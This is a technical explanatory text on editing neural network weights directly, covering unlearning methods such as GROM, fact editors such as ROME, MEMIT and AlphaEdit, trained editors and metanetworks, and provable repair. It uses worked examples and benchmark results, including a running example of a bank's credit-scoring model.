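Language models have more matrices that can be edited this way. They are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each block reads this list and adds its result back. A feed-forward block has two main matrices. The output of the first, the up-projection, passes through a function like σ. The output of the second, the down-projection, goes straight into the residual stream, so this matrix can be edited. The edit can also be made to the matrix that writes the output of an attention block (the part that moves information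 between tokens) or to the final matrix, which scores each possible next token.

Batorski and colleagues tested this by editing different matrices. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, editing the down-projection raised a combined score for forgetting and utility from 0.46 to 0.63, and editing the attention output raised it to 0.62. Editing the up-projection or the attention query matrix left it at 0.46. On one of their other tests, however, editing the attention value matrix scored 0.79, the same as editing the down-projection, even though the value matrix does not write directly to the residual stream. It therefore seems safer to assume that the calculation is reliable only for matrices that write directly to the residual stream, but that editing other matrices can sometimes work.

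### Writing facts: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The best-known formulas related to this one replace facts in a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as one about the location of the Space Needle, scrambled the subject's name, and then restored the model's internal activity one place at a time to see which change brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the activity of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most.

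This suggested treating a down-projection as a lookup table. Its input, the key k, stands for the subject, and its output, the value v, carries what the model knows about the subject. ROME, their editing method, makes the layer return a new value for one key:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the layer's inputs on a sample of Wikipedia text, much as the retain term does in A. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The change is a rank-one matrix, so it shifts the output along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on 10,000 test facts.

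*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as least squares with an equality constraint. The method must insert the new fact exactly and preserves what it can, whereas a penalty would let it trade one goal against the other. In the two-weight example, the constraint would make the forget output exactly 0 even if the forget and retain inputs were identical, in which case the retain output would also fall to 0.

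MEMIT gives up the equality in order to insert many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive the update

Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the new keys, R holds the difference between the wanted and current values, and C₀ summarises ordinary inputs. It has the same structure as the formula for P, with R in place of D. A typical setting weights the average ordinary input 15,000 times as heavily as one new key. The derivation assumes that training left W as the least-squares solution for everything it already stores, which is a convenient idealisation.

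"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" used a method called MEMIT to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, or 89.7% when the question was rephrased, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%, which shows that repeated edits can damage a model.

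*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old knowledge by dropping the retain term and restricting the edit to directions orthogonal to every retained input, called the null space of those inputs. For any edit in the null space, P X_r is exactly zero. In the two-weight example with the retain input (0.8, 0.6), the only such direction is (0.6, −0.8). Without a ridge, the edit becomes (−1, 1.33), which brings the forget output to 0 and keeps the retain output at exactly 1.40. The output on (0, 1) rises to 2.33, slightly further than before, because the restriction protects only the listed inputs.

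With 100,000 sampled inputs, hardly any direction is completely empty. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the inputs use it, is at most 0.01, so their guarantee is only approximate. After 2,000 sequential edits with their method, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the new answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Its score on similar subjects that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with their method and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

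Projection can also prevent an edit from having any effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, point out that if the forget inputs have no component in the empty directions, no permitted edit can affect them. This is the case of identical inputs again. Their method uses null-space projection for unlearning, but puts the change in a separate matrix inserted after the feed-forward block. Removing that matrix restores the original model, which is useful for testing but means the method is no better than post-processing at erasing someone's data.

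### Removing a record with one Newton step

In all these methods, someone has to choose the new output. For erasure, the natural target is the model that retraining without the erased data would produce, and in some cases one calculation comes close to it.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from weights w* that minimise the training loss. Deleting a record changes the loss, so its minimum moves. Their update estimates the new position:

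w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the deleted record's loss at w*, which measures how strongly that record was pulling on the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves in each direction. The calculation is called a Newton step.

Suppose a model has one weight, trained to minimize its total squared distance from the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best value is their average, 3. Removing the 6 gives g = 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and H = 2 + 2 = 4. The new weight is 3 − 6/4 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The step is exact for any least-squares model because the loss is quadratic. For such a model, H is built from products of the remaining inputs with themselves, like the retain term in A.

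For logistic regression, which is often used for credit scoring, the loss is not exactly quadratic, so the step lands slightly away from the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues show that even a tiny error can reveal that a record was in the training data, for example when a weight that would be exactly zero without the record is slightly non-zero. They hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during training. They can then certify that the edited model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. This means that the probability of any outcome differs between the two by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11.

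The certificate has two conditions that the bank may not meet. First, the model must have been trained with the random term, unless it is a least-squares model. Second, the loss must be convex, with a single minimum, and regularised to penalise large weights. A neural network's loss has many minima, so a Newton step from one of them may not reach the weights that retraining would have produced. One way around this is to treat only the last layer as the model. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) applies the same step to the classifier weights of a deep network. The step alone does not remove traces of the record from earlier layers.

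In the worst case, the error also grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a bank that keeps receiving erasure requests would eventually have to retrain its model.

### Subtracting a task, and building in a steering vector

Other single-step edits don't require solving a least-squares problem. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a copy of the model on the behaviour they want to remove. They subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get a task vector. Subtracting this vector from the original weights moves them in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

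"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments to make it more toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. With CLIP, an image model, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 72.9%.

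The formula has no retain set, so preserving other behaviour depends on the unwanted behaviour having its own direction in the space of weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting of binary classification tasks, that subtraction can unlearn one task when the others are unrelated to it or contradict it. The proof does not cover tasks that rely on the same patterns, which are the hard case for every method here.

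The result also depends on how much of the vector is subtracted. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers task vectors between different image models. Subtracting half a vector lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and 1.7 points on ImageNet, while subtracting all of it lowered accuracy by 35.2 and 6.7 points. Subtracting more than the whole vector reduced wanted and unwanted abilities together.

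Steering vectors are the starting point for another kind of edit. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's internal activity when it shows some behaviour and when it does not. Developers usually add it to the residual stream every time the model runs, which leaves the weights alone. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn it into a permanent change instead. Each attention head or feed-forward neuron that writes to the residual stream gets a rank-one update

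ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

The direction v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, so the output can move only along it. The direction k̂ is proportional to Wᵀv, which makes the edit strongest on inputs where the component already pushes along v. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's typical output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the total size of the edit and how many components it changes. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets an edit strength of 0.29, one with g = −0.5 gets −0.29, and one with g = 0.2 gets no edit.

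Sun and colleagues tried this on several language models, most with 2 to 8 billion weights. They report that the edits did 17.2% better than ordinary steering on safety, 9.8% better on truthfulness and 12.2% better at shortening the model's reasoning, when both methods were compared at equal performance on other tasks. This formula also has no retain set. It protects other behaviour only by keeping the edit small and confined to a few components, so the developer has to test for side effects afterwards.

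### GROM's results on language models

GROM applies the least-squares formula to whole collections of text, and the main choice is the target D. For benchmarks that test what the model writes, each column of D pushes the output away from the token that came next in the forget text. The push is weaker for tokens that are also common in the retain text. A token that makes up 0.10% of the forget text and 0.02% of the retain text gets 80% of the full push, and one that is equally common in both gets none. For multiple-choice benchmarks, suppressing particular words has little effect, so every column of D is the same random direction, which scrambles the layer's output on the forgotten subject.

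Batorski and colleagues ran GROM on three main benchmarks:

- TOFU asks questions about invented authors. The model must forget 5% or 10% of them and still answer questions about the others, about real authors and about the world.
- MUSE uses long texts. In its News version the model must forget some BBC articles and keep others. In its Books version it must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan wiki about them. The tests measure word-for-word copying, knowledge of the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data.
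- WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, here biosecurity. MMLU, a broad exam, measures the general knowledge that should stay.

| Benchmark and model | To forget: before → after | To keep: before → after | Minutes: GROM / fine-tuning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Probability of the answer 0.99 → 0.00 | Utility 0.62 → 0.62 | 1.8 / 2.4–3.3 |
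| TOFU 10%, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Probability of the answer 0.88 → 0.00 | Utility 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.5 / 0.6–6.9 |
| MUSE News, Llama 2 (7 billion) | Copying 58.3 → 15.7; knowledge 62.9 → 24.0 | Knowledge 54.3 → 26.4 | 0.3 / 18.0–42.4 |
| MUSE Books, ICLM (7 billion) | Copying 99.6 → 2.4; knowledge 58.3 → 36.9 | Knowledge 67.0 → 65.6 | 0.3 / 26.7–62.5 |
| WMDP biosecurity, Llama 3 (8 billion) | Accuracy 0.73 → 0.29 | MMLU 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.2 / 20.2–23.9 |

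GROM's speed is impressive, especially on WMDP and MUSE, and it had the best combined score for forgetting and utility on all five tests. On WMDP, the model's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its MMLU score fell by ten points, which is a serious drop, but every fine-tuning method in the comparison lowered the score more.

GROM's weak result is on MUSE News, where it lost half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Four of the five other methods kept more. GROM still scored best overall because it came closest to a retrained model on the privacy test, where most of the others did badly. It would be a poor choice on that data for an operator who cares mainly about keeping the model useful.

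The steady utility score on TOFU also hides some losses. In the 5% test, the probability the model gave to correct answers about authors it was meant to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.78. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so it depends most on the lowest ones, and small gains on measures that started low offset this drop.

In the same test, GROM removed more than retraining did. A model retrained without the 5% of authors still reproduced 39% of the reference answers' wording, by a standard measure of overlap, presumably because much of that wording is generic, while GROM's edited model reproduced 5%. This extra removal raises TOFU's combined score, which is 0.79 for GROM and 0.71 for the retrained model, so the score cannot be measuring closeness to retraining. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that even matching the retrained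 model on a limited set of prompts would not prove exact unlearning, which requires the edited and retrained weights to have the same probability distribution.

GROM's edits held up well when the weights were rounded to 4-bit precision. Operators often round weights this way to save memory, but it can bring back content that seemed to have been removed. In models edited with SimNPO, the strongest fine-tuning method on MUSE, rounding raised word-for-word copying from 0 to 72.5 on Books and from 2.3 to 38.7 on News. In models edited with GROM, copying rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 on Books and fell from 15.7 to 13.5 on News. Rounding did reduce the knowledge that GROM's Books model should have kept, from 65.6 to 45.1, but the unedited model had a similar loss.

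Batorski and colleagues also compared GROM with the fact editors on the kind of task those editors were designed for, removing 50 facts at a time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights originally gave the unwanted answers 40.4% of the time. GROM cut this to 4.1% with no loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts, while MEMIT cut it to 35.2% and AlphaEdit to 34.1%. ROME had no effect.

An explicit formula also lets anyone with the data calculate how much each forgotten example contributed to the edit, without solving the whole problem again. In the 10% TOFU test, the largest contribution among 400 examples was 4.2% of the size of the edit. An operator could include such a figure in its reply to an erasure request, though it would not show what remains of the person's data in the model.

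### What "single step" leaves out

GROM calculates the new weights in one step for each matrix. It edits one layer on WMDP and four to six on TOFU and MUSE. Editing a layer changes the next layer's input, so GROM runs the data through the model again after each edit.

To choose which layers to edit, GROM scores each one by how directly it promotes the tokens to be forgotten, then picks a run of neighbouring layers with a high average score. On the 5% TOFU test, editing the six chosen layers gave a combined score of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for six random layers.

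The settings matter just as much. On the 10% TOFU test, Batorski and colleagues found that leaving out the retain term (w_r = 0) reduced utility to zero, while setting w_r to 1,600 prevented most of the forgetting. Varying the ridge over a hundredfold range made little difference. Each task needs its own values, and the strength of the push was 65 on one TOFU test and 1,000 on the other. Their analysis covers 23 combinations of settings. At half a minute each, the edits would take about 12 minutes, plus the time to evaluate every result. The published times cover one edit and exclude loading the model, preparing the data and evaluating the result. But fine-tuning methods also need tuning, and each of their trials takes longer, so GROM's practical advantage may be larger than the table suggests.

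Other methods need more computation besides the formula. ROME and MEMIT use gradient descent to find the value that makes the model state the new fact, then solve for the weights. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allows MEMIT up to 25 gradient steps per fact and reports about nine hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, roughly three seconds each. Wang and colleagues also find their targets by gradient descent. Task vectors require fine-tuning a copy of the model, and Sun and colleagues choose their settings by testing a grid of combinations on validation data.

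The operator has to choose the target, because no formula supplies it. To suppress a passage of text, the operator can take the unwanted tokens from the passage. The target is harder to choose for the bank's error gap, because equalised odds concerns the rates for whole groups and does not specify whose score should move or by how much. The bank could request higher scores for the creditworthy applicants in group B whom the network rejects, and no change elsewhere. Least squares would then find the best weights for that request, but the formula does not account for the cut-off, so the bank would probably have to adjust D several times.

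## Can a network be trained to edit other networks?

A formula like GROM's requires a new calculation for every new model, which means recording new layer inputs and usually tuning new settings. Someone who expects to make many edits of the same kind can do most of this work in advance by training a second network, the editor, on a large number of practice edits. Training may take hours or days, but each later edit requires only one pass through the editor, which takes a fraction of a second.

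Researchers first built editor networks to correct facts in language models. Each editor worked on one model and could correct many facts. In 2025 Kalogeropoulos and colleagues instead trained editors that each apply one requirement to many networks, which is closer to what an auditor would want.

### Turning gradients into edits

MEND, which converts a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update, is the best-known editor for facts. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because following the gradient directly tends to overfit, even though the gradient contains much of the information an edit needs. The model may learn the answer to one exact question and fail on a rephrasing, or change its answers to unrelated questions.

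The size of the gradient makes the conversion difficult. A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a gradient of 100 million numbers, and even a simple linear map from that gradient to a rank-one edit would need 2 trillion weights of its own. For a single token, however, the gradient is itself a rank-one matrix, δuᵀ. Here u is the list of inputs to the layer, and δ records how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. MEND's editor takes only these two lists, 20,000 numbers in all, and returns two new ones, ũ and δ̃. The edit is

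W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that also comes from training. Before training, the editor returns its inputs unchanged, so the edit starts out as a plain gradient step.

Each round of training simulates one edit. For example, the editor might change the model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" One part of the loss measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased version of the question, and the other measures how much its outputs have changed on an unrelated question, perhaps about football. The loss is again a weighted sum of a requirement objective and a preservation objective, but here it is used to train the editor, which can then make real corrections without minimising it again.

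Training MEND takes less than a day on one graphics card, even for editing models with more than 10 billion weights. Meng and colleagues found that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took more than 12 hours.

MEND makes several edits at once by adding them together, and they can cancel each other out. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One edit should raise the output by 1 when the input is (1, 0), and another should lower it by 1 when the input is (0.8, 0.6). The weight changes (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) each work on their own, but their sum, (0.2, −0.6), raises the first output by only 0.2 and lowers the second by only 0.2.

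Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, replaced the sum with a least-squares problem. Their method, MALMEN, uses the editor to work out the output change D wanted for each fact, then looks for one edit that comes closest to all of them:

P = D Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + μI)⁻¹

This is the formula behind GROM without the retain term. X holds the facts' layer inputs, and μ is a ridge. In the example, with a negligible ridge, the formula gives (1, −3), which changes the outputs by exactly 1 and −1. MALMEN combines the two approaches: a trained network sets the target, and a formula computes the weights. It uses the same editor design as MEND but could edit hundreds of times as many facts at once, in models of up to 6 billion weights.

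### Editing the same model thousands of times

An editor also goes out of date, because every edit changes the model it was built for. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that editors of this type tend to fail after about 100 successive edits. Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. The editor makes each edit on the model left by the previous one, and training adjusts the editor only at the end of the sequence. Each edit is scored on the new fact, the last few facts before it (older ones count less) and the size of the change. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent, each edit as an action and the language model as the environment.

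They made 8,000 edits, in batches of 20, to three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives the share of edits that still worked at the end on ZsRE, a set of questions and answers. The times include training the editor or preparing the formula.

| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 |
| MALMEN | 9.9% | 46.6% | 0% | 2.28 |
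| MALMEN, editor retrained as the model changes | 12.2% | 57.0% | 0% | 9.43 |
| AlphaEdit (a formula) | 86.8% | 81.2% | 0% | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 84.4% | 71.1% | 0.22 |

Retraining MALMEN's editor along the way helped only a little, so an outdated editor cannot fully explain its failures. Later edits probably also overwrite earlier ones, and RLEdit's score directly penalises this. However, MALMEN did nearly as well as RLEdit on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, reaching 94.6% with Gemma 2 compared with RLEdit's 95.4%.

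On Llama 3, RLEdit is only slightly better than AlphaEdit at making edits last, and its main advantage is speed. Li and colleagues tested only factual corrections. *HiEdit* (2026) uses the same reinforcement-learning formulation for streams of thousands of edits.

### Reading a network as a graph

None of these editors can reduce the bank's error gap, because each needs a question and its correct answer. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues instead use a metanetwork, which takes another network's weights as input. It needs no request because it is trained to meet a specific requirement. One metanetwork reduces error gaps, another removes input features and a third removes weights.

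Such an editor has to cope with the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that computes

2σ(3x) + 5σ(x − 1)

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Its incoming weights are 3 and 1, its constants 0 and −1, and its outgoing weights 2 and 5. Swapping the two neurons changes these to 1 and 3, −1 and 0, and 5 and 2. The stored numbers are now in a different order, but both networks return 17 when x is 2, and they agree on every other input as well. A layer of 64 neurons has more than 10⁸⁹ such orderings.

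An editor that treats the weights as one long list might learn to reduce the first weight. In a copy of the network with its neurons swapped, the first weight belongs to a different neuron, so the same rule would produce a different function. A good editor should be equivariant, meaning that reordering the neurons before the edit reorders the edited weights in the same way and changes nothing else.

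Kalogeropoulos and colleagues achieve this by treating the network as a graph:

1. Every neuron becomes a node that carries the neuron's constant, and every weight becomes an edge that carries its value.
2. Each node and edge gets a label for its role. Hidden neurons in the same layer share a label because they are interchangeable. Each input and output neuron has its own, since income and debt cannot trade places. Further labels record details such as which function σ a layer uses.
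3. Nodes exchange messages along the edges, in both directions, and update their own descriptions. The same small function computes every message of a given kind, and each node combines its messages in a way that ignores their order, so renumbering the neurons makes no difference. After five or six rounds, information can travel across the whole of a small network.
4. The metanetwork turns the final descriptions into a proposed change for every weight and constant.

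The new weights are the old ones plus a scaled version of this change:

θ′ = θ + γF(θ)

F is the metanetwork, and γ is a scale that starts at 0.1 and changes during training. Predicting a change is usually easier than predicting the new weights from scratch, because a change of zero already gives a working network. To decide which features to keep, the metanetwork scores each input node using the node's final description. For pruning, it scores each edge in the same way.

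### Training on a population of networks

The training loss is the familiar objective, averaged over many networks:

average of [ d(θ, θ′) + λ · r(θ′) ]

In each training step, the metanetwork edits a batch of 32 or 64 networks. The original and edited versions of each network then process a sample of data, and their outputs and the new weights determine the loss. Gradients flow back through the edited networks to the metanetwork. Training adjusts only the metanetwork's weights and requires no examples of correct edits.

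The data sample can be much smaller than the original networks' training set and need not overlap with it. Once trained, the metanetwork needs no data to make an edit, so it suits an outside auditor who can obtain the weights but not the customer records. Measuring the error gap after the edit still requires labelled data.

Each metanetwork is trained for one value of λ, which sets the trade-off between compliance and preservation. A bank that wants to compare ten trade-offs therefore needs about ten metanetworks, although each can edit any number of suitable networks.

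Kalogeropoulos and colleagues needed many networks that did the same job, so they trained 4,000 on Adult, a census dataset about income, and 4,000 on Bank Marketing. The networks had one to four layers of 32 to 64 neurons, with varied activation functions and training settings. The researchers saved each network early in training, halfway through and at the end, which gave 12,000 networks per dataset. They included inaccurate ones, partly because imperfect networks are easier to collect in practice.

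### Results on small networks

Each of the three requirements had different baselines. For data minimisation, one baseline ranked the input features by importance and blanked out the least important. A stronger baseline also trained a new network to imitate the original without those features. The metanetwork had the best trade-off on both datasets, and its lead grew as more features had to be removed. A version that chose the features but didn't change the other weights did about as well as the simple baseline, so most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the remaining weights.

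The comparison with the imitating network is the most convincing of the three, because that network was trained to minimise the same divergence from the original outputs. But the baseline used one ranking of features for the whole dataset, while the metanetwork could choose different features for each network.

For bias mitigation, the requirement was to reduce the equalised odds difference, a measure of the gap in error rates between men and women. At the same gap, the metanetwork changed the outputs less than any of the four post-processing methods it was compared with, and it reached smaller gaps than two of them could. Two of the four, CalEqOdds and ThresholdOpt, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, each produced a single result rather than a range of trade-offs.

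This evidence is weaker because Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report it only for Adult, and because they compare the methods on exactly the two quantities the metanetwork was trained on. Post-processing methods generally aim to keep decisions accurate, not to keep probabilities close to the original. A tougher test for the bank's purposes would fine-tune each network directly on d + λr, starting from its original weights, which none of the four fairness baselines does.

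For pruning, the metanetwork again had the best trade-off on both datasets, ahead of random deletion, a gradient-based rule, and simplified versions of SNIP and Lottery Ticket. Adjusting the remaining weights helped most when few were left.

The paper presents these trade-offs as curves without printed values, so it gives a ranking but no precise margins. It does give the time each method took to edit one network:

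| Requirement | Baselines, seconds | Metanetwork, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Feature selection, with or without a new network: about 32 | 0.03 |
| Equal error rates | ThresholdOpt 0.08; FairCls 0.17; CalEqOdds 0.37; RejectOption 4.36 | 0.03 |
| Pruning | Random or smallest weights 0.003; gradient rule 0.02; Lottery Ticket 0.05; SNIP 0.41 | 0.03 |

These times do not include training the metanetwork and its population. The metanetwork saves about 32 seconds per edit compared with feature selection, so it takes roughly 110 edits to make up for each hour of preparation. Compared with ThresholdOpt, it saves 0.05 seconds per edit, so it takes 72,000 edits. That the metanetwork changes the outputs less and offers a choice of compromises are therefore better reasons than speed to prefer it for fairness.

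The population can be smaller than 12,000, at least for pruning on Adult. With 10% of the training networks, the metanetwork still beat all the baselines except at the extremes. With 25%, it beat them clearly across the whole range, and going from 50% to 100% made almost no difference. But even 10% could mean several hundred training runs, which is a lot of preparation for a bank that could retrain its one network in an hour. The method makes more sense for a vendor or auditor with many networks for the same task.

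### Applying two editors in sequence

An organisation may have to meet several requirements at once. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested whether separately trained editors can work in sequence, with the first removing input features and the second pruning weights. They tried all 30 pairings of five feature-removing editors with six pruning editors. The pairings gave better trade-offs than applying the strongest baseline for each task in the same order.

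This works only if the first editor's output still resembles the networks the second editor trained on. The preservation objective helps because it discourages drastic changes, and the experiment suggests it helped enough in this case.

The test did not include fairness, which may be harder to combine with other edits. A pruning editor is designed only to stay close to the network it receives and does not account for error gaps. A few small changes near the cut-off could reopen a gap that the first editor had closed, while hardly affecting the average divergence. The bank would need to measure the gap again after the last edit.

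### Limits of a trained editor

Each metanetwork serves one task and one kind of data. An editor trained on networks that predict income from census records cannot edit the bank's default model. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that networks for many different tasks would be easier to collect, since public repositories are full of them. But a general editor would also need information about each task's data, a problem they leave to future work.

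The training loss is also an average, and so are the published results. Suppose an editor leaves an average equalised odds difference of 0.05 across ten networks. Nine of them might be at 0.03 and the tenth at 0.23. If the tenth is the bank's, its applicants face a difference of 0.23 despite the low average. The method that searches for an exact point on the Pareto front does not solve this, because its guarantee covers only the training examples, not new networks or new data.

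The bank can at least measure the result on its own network and reject a bad edit, or try an editor trained with another λ. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, who oppose full automation, expect experts to check each edited model before deploying it.

### Moving to larger networks

All of these experiments used fully connected networks with at most about 10,000 weights. The graph method needs a lot of memory for larger networks because it processes every weight individually in every round of messages. On a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) with about 21 million weights, one round took 52 gigabytes of memory during training, and two rounds did not fit on a 64-gigabyte graphics card.

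*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reduces the computation needed by working at several levels of detail. After one round of messages between individual neurons, the new metanetwork merges each layer into a single node. For the vision transformer, this shrinks the graph from 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges to 88 nodes and 123 edges. Further rounds on the small graph take almost no computation and let distant layers exchange information quickly.

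To edit individual weights, the metanetwork combines each layer's summary with the detailed description of each neuron and weight from the first round. Copying the summary alone to every neuron in the layer would lose the differences between them. The metanetwork then runs a final round of messages at full detail.

The editing experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. The researchers trained 1,600 of these networks and kept 8,000 saved versions. All versions from one training run went into the same group, so no test network was an earlier or later version of a training network. The task was narrower than in the earlier pruning experiment. A fixed rule first met the sparsity requirement by deleting the smallest weights, and the metanetwork then only adjusted the remaining weights to bring the outputs back towards those of the original network.

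The hierarchical metanetwork lost less accuracy than the older design, especially at moderate levels of pruning. Each edit took 60 milliseconds. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also ran the comparison that their fairness experiment lacked, by fine-tuning each of 1,200 pruned test networks directly on the same objective:

| Weights remaining | Fine-tuning steps needed to match the edit's accuracy | After 1,500 steps, does starting from the edit help? |
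|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 10 | No difference |
| 50% | About 50 | No difference |
| 20% | About 200 | Yes, half the accuracy loss |

These savings are modest. Each step uses 128 images, so fine-tuning matches the edit after about 1,300 images in the mildest case and 26,000 in the hardest, and then continues to improve. The 1,120 training runs behind the metanetwork took roughly 20,000 steps each. If each edit saves 200 steps, recovering that computation would take more than 100,000 edits. The calculation would change for someone who already had a collection of networks or who lacked images, since the metanetwork can edit without any. The metanetwork's clearest practical use may be to provide a starting point for fine-tuning a heavily pruned network.

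The same paper applies metanetworks to vision transformers with up to 86 million weights, but only to make predictions about them. On transformers of about 21 million weights, the hierarchical design explained 98% of the variation in accuracy from the weights alone, compared with 67% for the older design. This suggests that the hierarchical design can extract useful information from much larger networks, which a metanetwork would also need to do to edit them.

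Its predictions were much worse for unfamiliar networks. In one test, the researchers excluded from training every transformer that began from a particular pretrained model. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings of accuracy fell from 0.89 on familiar starting points to 0.20 on the excluded one, and the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average. In another test, a metanetwork trained on transformers of up to 48 million weights had a ranking correlation of 0.85 for new designs within that range, but 0.21 for those with 60 to 86 million. An editor might also fail on networks from unfamiliar sources, and a failed edit does more damage than a wrong prediction.

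Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have not tested data minimisation or equal error rates on any of these larger networks, and they acknowledge that models with billions of weights remain a challenge.

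## Can an edit be guaranteed to meet the requirement?

Most of the results so far are averages, which do not guarantee anything about a particular network or input. Provable repair computes an edit along with a mathematical proof that the edited network meets a stated condition on stated inputs.

Suppose the bank has to ensure that an applicant's age does not change the decision. It could make a claim of three different strengths:

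| Strength | What the bank could say | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Changing the age changes the decision for 1% of test applicants | The 1%, and anyone unlike the test applicants |
| On every listed example | For these 100 applicants, none of the ages we tried changes the decision | Every other applicant, and every age not tried |
| On every input in a region | For these 100 applicants, no age from 18 to 90 changes the decision, even if their income differs by up to £100 | Applicants outside the 100 regions |

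Testing can establish a claim about listed examples, but a region usually contains too many inputs to test, or infinitely many.

### Repair as a linear program

The method that made this practical is PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate with a very small network. For a positive input x, it computes

N(x) = −σ(x) + σ(x − 1)

where σ again replaces negative numbers with zero. The network returns −0.5 when x is 0.5, and −1 when x is 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0.

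Let a be the change to the first neuron's weight, b the change to the second neuron's weight, and c the change to the second neuron's constant. At x = 0.5 only the first neuron is on, meaning that its input is positive and passes through σ unchanged. At x = 1.5 both are on. Multiplying out gives two conditions:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0

Both conditions are linear in a, b and c, so finding the smallest total change that satisfies them is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. The first condition requires a to be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second requires 1.5b + c to be at least 1.7. Raising b meets this with a smaller change than raising c, because b is multiplied by 1.5. The smallest edit is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

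The conditions are linear because the edit changes only one layer and every neuron stays on or off as before, so the rest of the network multiplies the change by fixed numbers and adds the results. Editing two layers at once would multiply the unknown changes by each other, making the conditions nonlinear.

However, an edit can switch neurons on or off, as this one does at x = 0.5. With the new weights, the second neuron receives 2.13 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.07, so it turns on and moves the output to −0.73, outside the limit. Such switching makes exact repair of an ordinary network very hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method could repair only three points of a small aircraft network after several days.

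PRDNN avoids this problem by running two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy uses those settings to compute the output. The edit cannot switch a neuron on or off, so the linear conditions hold exactly. For smooth functions such as tanh, the edited copy replaces the function with its tangent line at the original copy's value.

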